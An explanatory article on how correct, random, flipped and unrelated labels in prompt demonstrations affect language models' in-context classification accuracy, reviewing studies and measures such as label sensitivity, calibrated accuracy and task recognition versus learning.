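# How incorrect examples in a prompt lower a language model's accuracy

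## Demonstrations, labels and how a wrong-label experiment works

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Someone who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can paste a few sorted reviews above a new one, and the model will usually sort the new one the same way. Researchers call each solved example a demonstration. A model tends to continue whatever pattern the demonstrations' answers set, even when those answers are wrong.

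Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, using SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. With no demonstrations, the model labelled 90.4% of the reviews correctly. Eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised that to 92.5%. When the same kind of prompt had "positive" and "negative" swapped in all eight demonstrations, the same model's accuracy fell to 47.4%, about the level of random guessing. Researchers try to explain why wrong demonstrations cause such drops in some cases but not in others.

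### What a language model predicts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The model writes by choosing a next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. It learns to do this in pretraining by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, and in the process it learns a great deal about language and the world. A model's prior is its tendency, learned in training, to favor certain answers before it sees any demonstrations.

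A language model can classify text by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the model a sentence that stops just before the label, such as "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable of the two counts as the model's answer, and all other tokens are ignored. The same rule applies when demonstrations come before the new input. If x₁ to xₖ are the example inputs, y₁ to yₖ their labels and x the new input, the answer is the allowed label y with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

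The choice of label words matters because the model saw those words in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 and popularised in-context learning, gave the options in two-way tasks meaningful names such as "True" and "False" rather than 1 and 0. A meaningful name lets the model use its prior, but it also means that a wrong label conflicts with what the model already associates with the input.

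Some experiments score the model's written answer instead of comparing the probabilities of the labels. Krishna Kumar let the model write up to three tokens, matched the first word to a label, and left answers that matched no label out of the score. Comparing probabilities always produces a label from the list, but a written answer may not match any of them, so scores from the two methods can differ a little for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

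Brown and colleagues also established the terms for the number of demonstrations. Zero-shot means none (usually just an instruction), one-shot means one, and few-shot means several, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. The model's weights do not change in any of these settings. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from training, and much of the later disagreement about wrong labels is about that question.

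### One prompt with five sets of labels

Here is a four-shot prompt for sorting film reviews, in a format close to the one that Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used for SST-2:

> Review: A warm and funny film. Answer: Positive
>
> Review: Dull from start to finish. Answer: Negative
>
> Review: The whole cast is superb. Answer: Positive
>
> Review: I wanted my money back. Answer: Negative
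>
> Review: A waste of an evening. Answer:

The prompt stops where the model's answer should begin. The right answer is "Negative". A wrong-label experiment keeps the reviews, their order and the layout, and changes only the words after "Answer:".

| Demonstration | Correct | Random | Flipped | Half wrong | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive | Bar |
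| Dull from start to finish. | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive | Foo |
| The whole cast is superb. | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Bar |
| I wanted my money back. | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Foo |

Correct labels match the dataset's own answers; many papers call them gold or ground-truth labels.

To assign random labels, the experimenter draws each one by chance from the allowed set. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which found that random labels barely lowered accuracy, gave every label the same chance. With two labels, each draw is then right half the time, so random labels are a much milder corruption than the word "random" suggests. Three of the four labels in the table happen to be right, which is not unusual, since exactly two of four draws are right in only 6 of the 16 possible cases. With six labels,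 a random label would be right one time in six.

Flipped labels are all made wrong by one fixed rule. In a two-way task, the rule swaps the two labels. With more labels, experimenters usually move each one along a cycle. Krishna Kumar, for example, changed "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction" and "contradiction" to "entailment". Other papers call such labels permuted or inverted. The flipped column in the table separates the good reviews from the bad ones as cleanly as the correct column does, with the names exchanged, so a model could learn a consistent rule from it. Random labels contain no such rule, which is why flipped labels can lower accuracy far more than random ones can.

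A half-wrong prompt has equal numbers of correct and flipped labels. In a task with two possible labels, it resembles the random condition on average, but the experimenter sets the number of errors rather than leaving it to chance. Researchers also vary the share of wrong labels in steps, from none to all.

Unrelated labels have no meaning for the task. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced "negative" with "foo" and "positive" with "bar". The word "foo" doesn't suggest a bad review, so the model has to work out the pairing from the demonstrations or guess. The pairing stays consistent, and an answer counts as correct if it fits. Min and colleagues tested a similar condition, but they used random English words as labels and also paired them with the inputs at random, so there was no consistent pairing to find.

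To measure accuracy, the experimenter draws a set of demonstrations from the dataset, gives them one kind of label, adds a test question and records the model's answer, then repeats this over many questions. Many prompts are needed because accuracy depends heavily on which demonstrations appear and in what order. Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, each with a new set of up to 40 demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 16 demonstrations per class by default, with a different set for each test question.

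### How to read the scores

Interpreting a low score with wrong labels requires at least two other scores. The zero-shot score shows how well the model does without demonstrations, and the score with correct demonstrations helps separate the effect of the wrong labels from the effect of having demonstrations at all. A third reference point is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. When all labels are equally common, chance level is one divided by the number of labels, so 50% for two labels and about 17% for six.

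In a two-way task with flipped demonstrations, accuracy well below chance is a sign that the model has learned the flipped rule. Suppose a model gets 80% right with correct labels. If it ignores the flipped labels and relies on its prior, it should stay near 80%. If it can no longer do the task and guesses, it should land near 50%. To fall well below 50%, it has to tell good reviews from bad ones and then give the opposite label. A model that adopted the flipped rule completely would drop from 80% to 20%, as Wei and colleagues point out, and a perfect classifier that did so would drop from 100% to 0%.

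Scores around 50% are harder to interpret. The 47.4% in Krishna Kumar's test could come from guessing, from giving nearly every review the same label, or from following the flipped rule on about half the reviews and the prior on the other half. Counting the answers that agreed with the flipped labels adds no information, because in a two-way task that share is always the remainder, here 52.6%. Small test sets add uncertainty. On 100 test questions, the number Wei and colleagues used per dataset, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so 45% on one dataset would not show that a model had adopted the flipped rule.

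Tasks with more than two labels need a further measure, since each input has more than one wrong label. Halawi and colleagues measured how often the model chose the wrong label that the flipped rule assigns, and divided that rate by the rate expected from guessing. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model is copying the rule, while a ratio near 1 suggests confusion.

All of this assumes that the experimenter scores the answers against the true labels, but some papers score them against the flipped labels used in the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) does this, so a high score there means that the model followed the flipped rule. The same behaviour could be scored as 20% in one paper and 80% in another.

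### Calibrated accuracy

Models also lean towards particular labels whatever the input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced the lean to three things: labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common in the training text. A strong lean can hide real ability. Take four new reviews and suppose that the model gives these probabilities:

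| True label | Probability of "Positive" | Probability of "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Negative | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Picking the more probable label for each review gives "Positive" all four times, for an accuracy of 50%. The model still ranks the reviews perfectly, because it gives "Positive" a higher probability for both good reviews than for either bad one. Calibrated accuracy corrects for the model's bias toward "Positive". In the version that Halawi and colleagues used, an answer counts as correct if the true label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset. The medians here are 0.70 for "Positive" and 0.30 for "Negative". Both good reviews exceed the first and both bad reviews exceed the second, so calibrated accuracy is 100%. The threshold is higher for tasks with more labels. With three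 labels, the true label's probability has to be in the top third of its values across the dataset.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the model's lean toward one label differently, by putting a string with no content, such as "N/A", where the test review would go. With one two-shot prompt, GPT-3 gave this string a 61.8% probability of being "Positive". The researchers then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the string with no content. If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being "Positive", the scores become 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative".

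The median rule assigns the two labels in equal numbers, which is fair only if the test set is balanced. If 80% of the reviews were positive, at least 30% of the answers would count as wrong however good the model was. Calibrated accuracy also measures how well a model ranks inputs, which may differ from the answers a user would see. For example, without calibration, the model in the table would call all four reviews positive. Krishna Kumar's percentages are plain accuracy and those of Halawi and colleagues are calibrated, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

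### What "the model knows better" means

Halawi and colleagues began from the conjecture that a model given wrong demonstrations "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. In the behavioural experiments, this means only that the model answers correctly with no demonstrations or correct ones, and wrongly with wrong ones. Krishna Kumar's averages give a rough estimate of how often this happens. If the model labels 90.4% of the reviews correctly with no demonstrations and 47.4% correctly after flipped ones, then the flipped demonstrations must change its answer from right to wrong on at least 43 of every 100 reviews.

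The zero-shot test can understate what a model can do. Brown and colleagues note that an instruction without examples may leave the expected answer format unclear, even to a person. A model that fails zero-shot but succeeds with correct demonstrations may have needed only to see the format, which is one reason careful experiments report both baselines.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) chose tasks where prior knowledge doesn't help, so models score at chance without demonstrations. In one task, the model must work out from examples that the made-up phrase "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". A wrong demonstration in these tasks conflicts with the other demonstrations but not with the model's prior, so saying that the model "knows better" can only mean that it succeeds when all the examples are correct. In *When Context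 Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used textbook facts, which a model may already know. They set these facts against demonstrations of a coherent false rule and sorted each answer by whether it matched the fact, the rule or neither.

### The parts of a transformer

Comparing prompts with answers shows that wrong labels do harm, but finding where the harm arises requires looking inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The running list at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, first through a set of attention heads and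 then through a feed-forward block. An attention head combines information from the current position and earlier ones, weighting some positions more than others, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Since each part only adds to the stream, researchers can work out how much a single head raised or lowered the score of "Positive". They can also apply the output step to the stream at a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens.

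*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components across layers and positions. In the film-review prompt, the model makes its prediction at the final "Answer:", and the wrong labels come earlier. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so any influence a wrong label has on the answer must pass through them.

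## Whether the labels in demonstrations matter

Krishna Kumar found that flipping the labels in demonstrations reduced a model's accuracy on film reviews to chance. Three years earlier, Min and colleagues had reported that correct labels hardly matter. The results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of wrong labels, different tasks and different ways of getting an answer from the model. Two later groups worked out how much these choices affect the result.

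### Random labels in 12 models

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, is a copy of GPT-2 Large with extra training on doing tasks from demonstrations. The researchers got answers from each model in two ways and counted each pairing of model and method as a separate model, for a total of 12. They used 26 datasets, of which 16 were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or paraphrases, and 10 were multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, and they repeated each test with five different sets of demonstrations. For GPT-3 and another large model, they had the resources for only six datasets and three sets of demonstrations.

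The direct method, described above, compares the probabilities of the labels. The channel method puts each label before its input and chooses the label y that gives the new input x the highest probability, P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y).

For the review "A waste of an evening", the channel method compares the probability of those words after "Negative" with their probability after "Positive". If the labels were equally common and the model's probabilities were consistent, the two methods would agree, by Bayes' rule. In practice they often disagree, and wrong labels affect them differently.

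Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of the 12 models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Classification was scored by macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each label, then averages across labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. MetaICL lost the least, between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Some of the loss came from changing the proportions of the labels rather than from pairing inputs with the wrong ones. When the researchers drew random labels in the dataset's proportions instead of with equal probability, GPT-J's loss with the channel method shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

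The researchers then varied the share of correct labels from 100% to 0%. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from correct demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. When the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, the gap between correct and random labels stayed small, at 0.8 to 1.6 points, except in classification with only four demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points.

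Min and colleagues reported other exceptions. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative. Scores also fell clearly on a few hate-speech datasets.

### What demonstrations contribute besides correct labels

If random labels do so little harm, demonstrations must help in some other way. To find out how, Min and colleagues started with random-label prompts and disrupted one more feature at a time, using five classification and four multiple-choice datasets.

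To test how much the input text matters, they replaced the example inputs with sentences of similar length from a news corpus. Scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method. They think scores fell because familiar inputs make the task more like the ordinary text prediction the model was trained on.

One experiment tested whether the set of labels matters by replacing the labels with random English words. This lowered performance by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, where the model produces a label, and by 0 to 2 points with the channel method, where the model is given a label and scores the input.

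The format of the demonstrations also mattered. Giving only inputs or only labels worked about as badly as giving no demonstrations, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) similarly found that a Mistral model did worse at detecting illicit promotion with 32 unlabeled examples than with none. But with the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its gain in classification when the demonstrations still alternated inputs and labels, even though the inputs were random news sentences and the labels were randomly assigned.

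Min and colleagues concluded that models do not learn new tasks from demonstrations if "learning" means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they do if it also includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout. Replies to their paper addressed the first claim.

### Two measures of how much labels matter

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets is a poor guide to any one of them. On a hate-speech dataset, they had seen accuracy differ by up to 80 points between prompts with correct labels and prompts with entirely wrong ones. They also wanted to quantify the effect of labels, which readers had until then had to judge from charts. Their main experiments used GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They mostly used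 the direct method and measured plain accuracy.

The first of their two measures, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope of a line. The experimenter makes prompts with different shares of correct labels, s, records the accuracy y for each share, and fits the line

y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity. It gives the points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. For GPT-J on TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, Kim and colleagues report these scores:

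| Correct labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.92% | 30.20% | 39.00% | 46.88% | 49.24% |

The best-fitting line is y = 20.8 + 0.317s, so the sensitivity is about 0.32. On average, making another 10% of the labels wrong lowers GPT-J's score by about 3.2 points, but the effect is uneven. The first quarter of correct labels adds 12 points and the last quarter adds 2.

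The other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), gives the share of the benefit of demonstrations that random labels destroy:

GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

On TREC, GPT-J scored 49.24% with correct labels, 28.08% with random labels and 21.60% with no demonstrations. The ratio is (49.24 − 28.08) / (49.24 − 21.60) = 0.77, so random labels removed about three quarters of the benefit of correctly labeled demonstrations. Kim and colleagues limit the ratio to values between 0 and 1. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, GPT-J scored 90.25% with correct labels, 53.58% with random labels and 75.46% with no demonstrations. The raw ratio of 2.48 becomes 1, which doesn't show that the model scored 22 points lower with random labels than with no demonstrations.

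The average sensitivity across the 17 datasets was 0.309. At that rate, random labels in a two-way task, half of them wrong, would lower accuracy by about 15 points, and entirely wrong labels would lower it by about 31. Sensitivity on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels raised accuracy a little, to 0.815 on the hate-speech dataset.

The highest sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most posts in that dataset have the same label. With no demonstrations, GPT-J scored 89.5%, which appears to be the score for giving every post the most common label. It scored 80.5% with correct demonstrations and 64.0% with uniformly random labels. But when the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the 16 demonstrations, which breaks the pairing but keeps the proportions, it scored 87.7%, higher than with the correct pairing. The losses on this dataset therefore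 probably come largely from changing the proportions of the labels. GLER doesn't reflect these losses, because correct demonstrations did worse than none, which makes the ratio negative, and negative ratios are set to 0.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the imbalanced datasets, using equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. Sensitivity to label correctness fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, so the pairing of inputs and labels matters on these datasets too.

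They also looked for ways to make models less sensitive. The channel method lowered sensitivity on average, with similar accuracy. They guess that a model relies more on its prior and less on the prompt when it produces a whole sentence than when it produces one label. Zhao and colleagues' calibration method lowered sensitivity and generally raised accuracy. Prompts that describe the task in more detail also helped. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 raised both accuracy and sensitivity.

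### How averages hide the effect

A model that can't do a task with correct labels has nothing to lose when the labels are wrong. Six of the 17 datasets show this well. These are GPT-J's accuracies with the direct method, as Kim and colleagues report them:

| Dataset | Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | Tone of financial news | 29.6% | 71.0% | 20.2% |
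| SST-2 | Tone of film reviews | 75.5% | 90.3% | 53.6% |
| TREC | Type of question | 21.6% | 49.2% | 28.1% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 52.7% | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Medical question pairs | Do two questions mean the same? | 49.5% | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| WNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 56.3% | 46.8% | 46.5% |

Random labels lowered accuracy by 51, 37 and 21 points on the first three datasets and by less than 3 points on each of the others. The last three are tasks with two possible labels, on which GPT-J was close to guessing even with correct labels. The average loss over all six is 19 points, but this is not representative of the individual results, and adding more hard tasks would bring it closer to zero. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern across all 17 datasets, with the model barely able to do the tasks where sensitivity was below 0.1.

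The original experiment had this problem too. Min and colleagues note that, with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and one of the other models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, and they gave those results less weight. The five classification datasets in their more detailed tests were also hard. In the later experiments, GPT-J scored only 51% to 60% on each of them with correct labels and the direct method. All three classification datasets that Min and colleagues could afford to run on GPT-3 came from this group. They used the channel method for many of their classification results, so GPT-J's direct-method scores don't apply exactly to those results, but the choice of datasets left little room for a large drop in accuracy.

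The two groups also got different results on the same datasets, so hard tasks explain only part of the disagreement. On Financial PhraseBank, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points in one experiment and 51 in the other. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since the larger loss shrinks to 36 points in macro-F1, the measure that Min and colleagues used. The rest presumably comes mostly from the channel method, which they used for their breakdown by dataset, and from small differences in the prompts.

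Averaging over the questions within a dataset can mislead in the same way. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. Its accuracy fell by 10 points, after a correction for chance, on the tenth of the questions with the largest drops, but gains on other questions cancelled the losses. GPT-4.1's average didn't change, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by nearly 20 points. The experiment used irrelevant text rather than wrong labels, but a stable average after random labels could hide similar changes on individual questions. Few of the experiments on labels report changes question by question.

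### Confidence, and every number of demonstrations

Accuracy measures only whether the model gives the correct label the highest probability. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also measured log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 after correctly labeled demonstrations and 0.60 after randomly labeled ones. It answers correctly both times, so accuracy stays the same, but the log likelihood falls from −0.11 to −0.51, not far above the −0.69 for a random guess between two labels.

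They also measured performance at every number of demonstrations that fits in the prompt, from none to the maximum. This took only one pass through each long prompt, because a model predicts every token from the ones before it, including the label of each demonstration. Its prediction for the first label is a zero-shot answer, its prediction for the second is a one-shot answer, and so on. The researchers averaged the resulting learning curves over 500 random sets of demonstrations. They tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, with up to 70 billion weights, on nine standard classification datasets.

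The random labels were drawn from the labels in the training data, which keeps the usual proportions and avoids the problem with lopsided datasets. Where a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the main results, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On SST-2 its log likelihood fell by 0.51, so the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct label fell to 60% of its value with correct labels. The effect on accuracy was often much smaller. On SST-2, log likelihood fell for all the Falcon models, but only Falcon-40B had a sizeable drop in accuracy.

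Some of the smaller models improved when given a few demonstrations with random labels, which fits the idea that demonstrations help a model recognise a task it already knows. As the number of random labels grew, log likelihood eventually got worse.

A stronger test needs a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the three researchers took 151 of their own private messages, removed 42 of low quality, such as links and meeting notes, and asked the models to tell which of them had written each of the remaining messages, 58 by one and 51 by the other. A model may already know in general how to identify an author, but it can learn how these two people write only from the demonstrations. Every model except the smallest instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations. This conflicts with the claim that models don't learn the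 link between inputs and labels from demonstrations. The result comes from only one small task, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that models never do this.

### Flipped labels and labels that change halfway

Kossen and colleagues next tested whether enough demonstrations can overcome a model's prior. They flipped all the labels, scored the answers against the flipped labels, and tracked accuracy and confidence as they added demonstrations. The models learned the flipped rule to some extent, and their accuracy on it rose well above guessing. However, their confidence levelled off below what the same models reached with correct labels.

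Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one label and high when it spreads the probability out. Probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33, while 60% and 40% have 0.67. On SST-2 at the maximum prompt length, the entropy of LLaMA-2-7B was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. For LLaMA-2-70B, the difference was only 0.17 on SST-2 but 1.00 on a four-way news task. Models learned the unrelated labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the correct labels but faster than the flipped ones.

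Kossen and colleagues infer from the flat curves that more demonstrations would not close the gap and that the prior has a permanent effect. The claim about more demonstrations is an extrapolation, since the prompts were already full. The prior also affects the models' confidence more than their choice of answer, so a model might appear to have switched to the flipped rule if a user reads only its answers. In some experiments, large models switch their answers more readily than small ones.

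The researchers tested whether instructions at the top of the prompt helped the model with flipped labels. One explained that negative means positive and vice versa, one told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and one told it to flip the meaning of all answers. The explanation and the order to flip could raise scores on SST-2 when there were few demonstrations, but with many, none of the three did better than no instruction.

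In a last experiment, the labelling rule changed partway through the prompt. One version began with N correct demonstrations and continued with flipped ones, another did the reverse, and a third alternated. After 2N demonstrations, all three versions contained equal numbers of correct and flipped labels. A learner that gave every example the same weight would treat them alike, but the models tended to follow whichever rule came last. Zhao and colleagues had already found that models favour a label that appears near the end of the prompt. Here both labels appear throughout, so the effect comes from how the recent demonstrations pair labels with inputs. The same number of wrong labels therefore does more harm just before the question than earlier in the prompt.

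### Why the first experiment found so little

Kossen and colleagues give four possible reasons why random labels seemed harmless in 2022:

1. The experiment didn't measure probabilities, which react to random labels more than accuracy does.
2. It used 16 demonstrations, and the effect grows with longer prompts.
3. Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
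4. On some tasks, performance may have been close to guessing.

The last reason seems the best supported, and it agrees with the scores that Kim and colleagues found. The first is also convincing, but it changes the question a little, because a shift in probability that leaves the answer the same may not matter to someone who sees only the answer. The second is weaker than it looks, because Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations, though only with MetaICL and GPT-J, and with prompts much shorter than the longest ones in the later work. Model size can't explain everything either, since random labels did GPT-3 little harm in the original experiment, though it was tested on a handful of mostly hard tasks. The channel method should probably be on the list too.

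The 2022 results support a more limited claim, that with 16 demonstrations, random labels often leave accuracy about the same, especially with the channel method, and that demonstrations help in several ways that don't depend on correct labels. Kim and colleagues show that random labels do lower accuracy on many tasks the model can do, and that the result depends on choices such as the template and the scoring. The private messages show that models can learn a link between inputs and labels that they did not learn in training. None of this contradicts the finding that format, input text and the set of labels matter a great deal.

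Both replies concern classification. Kossen and colleagues think it plausible that labels matter less in question answering, where knowing the answer to one question may not help much with the next. That would fit the smaller losses in accuracy found on multiple-choice tasks in 2022.

### Random and flipped labels test different things

A model that uses the labels in its prompt may still lose little accuracy when those labels are random, as a calculation with an imaginary learner shows. Suppose the learner considers only two rules for labelling film reviews, the normal one and the swapped one, and its prior favours the normal rule by a million to one. It assumes that nine labels in ten follow the true rule. Each correct label then multiplies the odds for the normal rule by 9, and each wrong label divides them by 9, so the learner uses every label it sees.

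Sixteen flipped labels divide the odds in favor of the correct rule by 9¹⁶, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. This outweighs the prior, so the learner adopts the swapped rule. An accuracy of 90% would fall to 10%.

With sixteen random labels, right and wrong ones mostly cancel out. The learner switches to the swapped rule only if at least 12 of the 16 are wrong, which happens in 3.8% of prompts. Its average loss is 0.038 × 80, or about 3 points. This learner pays full attention to labels, yet its loss is close to the 2.6 points that Min and colleagues found in classification.

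Real models are less simple than this calculation assumes. For example, they give more weight to recent demonstrations. But the calculation shows that random labels test whether a model needs the information in correct labels, while flipped labels test whether it will follow evidence against its prior. A model with a strong prior can easily stay accurate when labels are random and still fail to follow flipped labels.

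The all-wrong condition in the 2022 experiment comes closer to the second test. In a two-way task, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them. With more labels, Min and colleagues picked a wrong label at random each time, so there was no fixed rule to follow. Multiple choice has no fixed rule either, because each question has its own options. This may partly explain why GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification and almost nothing in multiple choice. Wrong labels barely affected MetaICL, which is better evidence of a model ignoring them, but its extra training may have taught it to do so. Min and colleagues suspect that such training pushes a model to rely on simple features like the format.

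### Demonstrations that resemble the question

Most of these experiments chose their demonstrations at random. Many practical systems instead search a collection of labelled examples for those most similar to the new input, because this usually raises accuracy. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels are still unimportant when demonstrations are chosen this way. Random labels clearly lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested. One exception was RTE, on which GPT-J already performed close to chance. Searching unlabelled text and attaching labels at random is therefore not a good way to save the cost of annotation.

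A likely reason is that similar texts tend to have the same label, so the labels of the retrieved examples already help indicate the answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. Models sorted political texts into categories, with written definitions of the categories and up to 20 retrieved examples in the prompt. In a dataset of reports of political violence in Pakistan, which had 12 categories, an average of 76% of the examples retrieved for a report shared a single label.

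The same study compared the models with a vote, which chooses the most common label among the retrieved examples without using a language model for the final answer. On the two tasks where retrieval helped most, the vote achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the examples. The model improved on the vote mainly when the retrieved labels disagreed, but most of the benefit came from the labels.

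The effect of changing those labels varied a lot between tasks. Mishra and colleagues reassigned the labels on the examples but kept the retrieved texts, their order and the written definitions. On the Pakistan reports, Llama-3.3-70B's score (a weighted F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.806 to 0.430, and Mistral-7B's fell from 0.774 to 0.455. The correct definitions in the prompt made up for only a small part of the loss. On sentences from party platforms, with 49 categories, Llama's score fell by only 0.027.

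### Tests on newer models

Recent tests have mostly supported the replies. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the random-label test on a small four-way task, matching descriptions to "dog", "cat", "bird" or "fish". Accuracy was 78% to 92% with equal numbers of each correct label and 45% to 73% with random labels. The loss varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 78% to 73%, while Pythia-1B, which is about the same size, fell from 78% to 46%. All the models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, although only about one in four random labels is correct in such a task. Pythia-1B's loss of 32 points is substantial, but Liu interprets the results as support for the original finding that random labels do little harm.

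*Learn to Select* (2025) compared methods for choosing demonstrations and found that reversed labels could lower performance substantially. Performance fell more on film and customer reviews than on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The paper's explanation is that labeling a bad review "positive" contradicts its text outright, while the line between subjective and objective is less sharp.

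The result closest to the original one comes from models that take audio as input. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels among audio demonstrations for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models followed the answer format as well as before, and their recognition of emotion in speech barely changed, but their speech recognition got noticeably worse. In speech recognition the label is a transcript, so a mismatched one can't be right by chance and is wrong in almost every word.

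Accuracy also depends on which labels are wrong, and neither the sensitivity nor the effect ratio measures this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used prompts with many demonstrations to compare two sets of labels with the same share of errors. A model had produced one set, so the errors were its own misjudgements, while the errors in the other set were random. Llama models did substantially better with the model-produced labels on every benchmark compared. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels, including the wrong ones, fit its understanding of the task better.

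## Recognising a known task and learning a new mapping

Labelled film reviews in a prompt can help a model in two ways. They can show it that the task is to sort reviews by tone, which it already learned to do in training, or they can show it which label goes with which kind of review. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning. Wrong labels should do little harm to a model that only recognises the task, because it doesn't use the pairing of reviews and labels, but a model that learns the pairing from the examples will learn an incorrect pairing if the labels are wrong.

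### Measuring the two abilities separately

Under pure task recognition, as Pan and colleagues define it, a prediction depends on the example inputs and on the labels, but not on which label goes with which input:

P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

Shuffling the labels among the reviews would not change such a model's answer.

The researchers compared three kinds of labels to separate the two abilities. Random labels kept the words "positive" and "negative" but were assigned to the examples at random, so a model that did well with them must have been recognising the task. Unrelated labels were numbers, letters or symbols, in a prompt that did not describe the task, so a model could do well only by learning which label went with which class. Even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative", so the researchers reassigned these labels to the classes for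 every prompt. With correct labels, a model could use both abilities.

The tests covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models, with up to 32 demonstrations. GPT-3 models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights, OPT from 350 million to 66 billion, and LLaMA from 7 billion to 65 billion.

| Labels | Ability tested | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more demonstrations |
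|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Recognition | Little change | Little change |
| Unrelated | Learning | Large gain | Large gain in large models, little in small ones |
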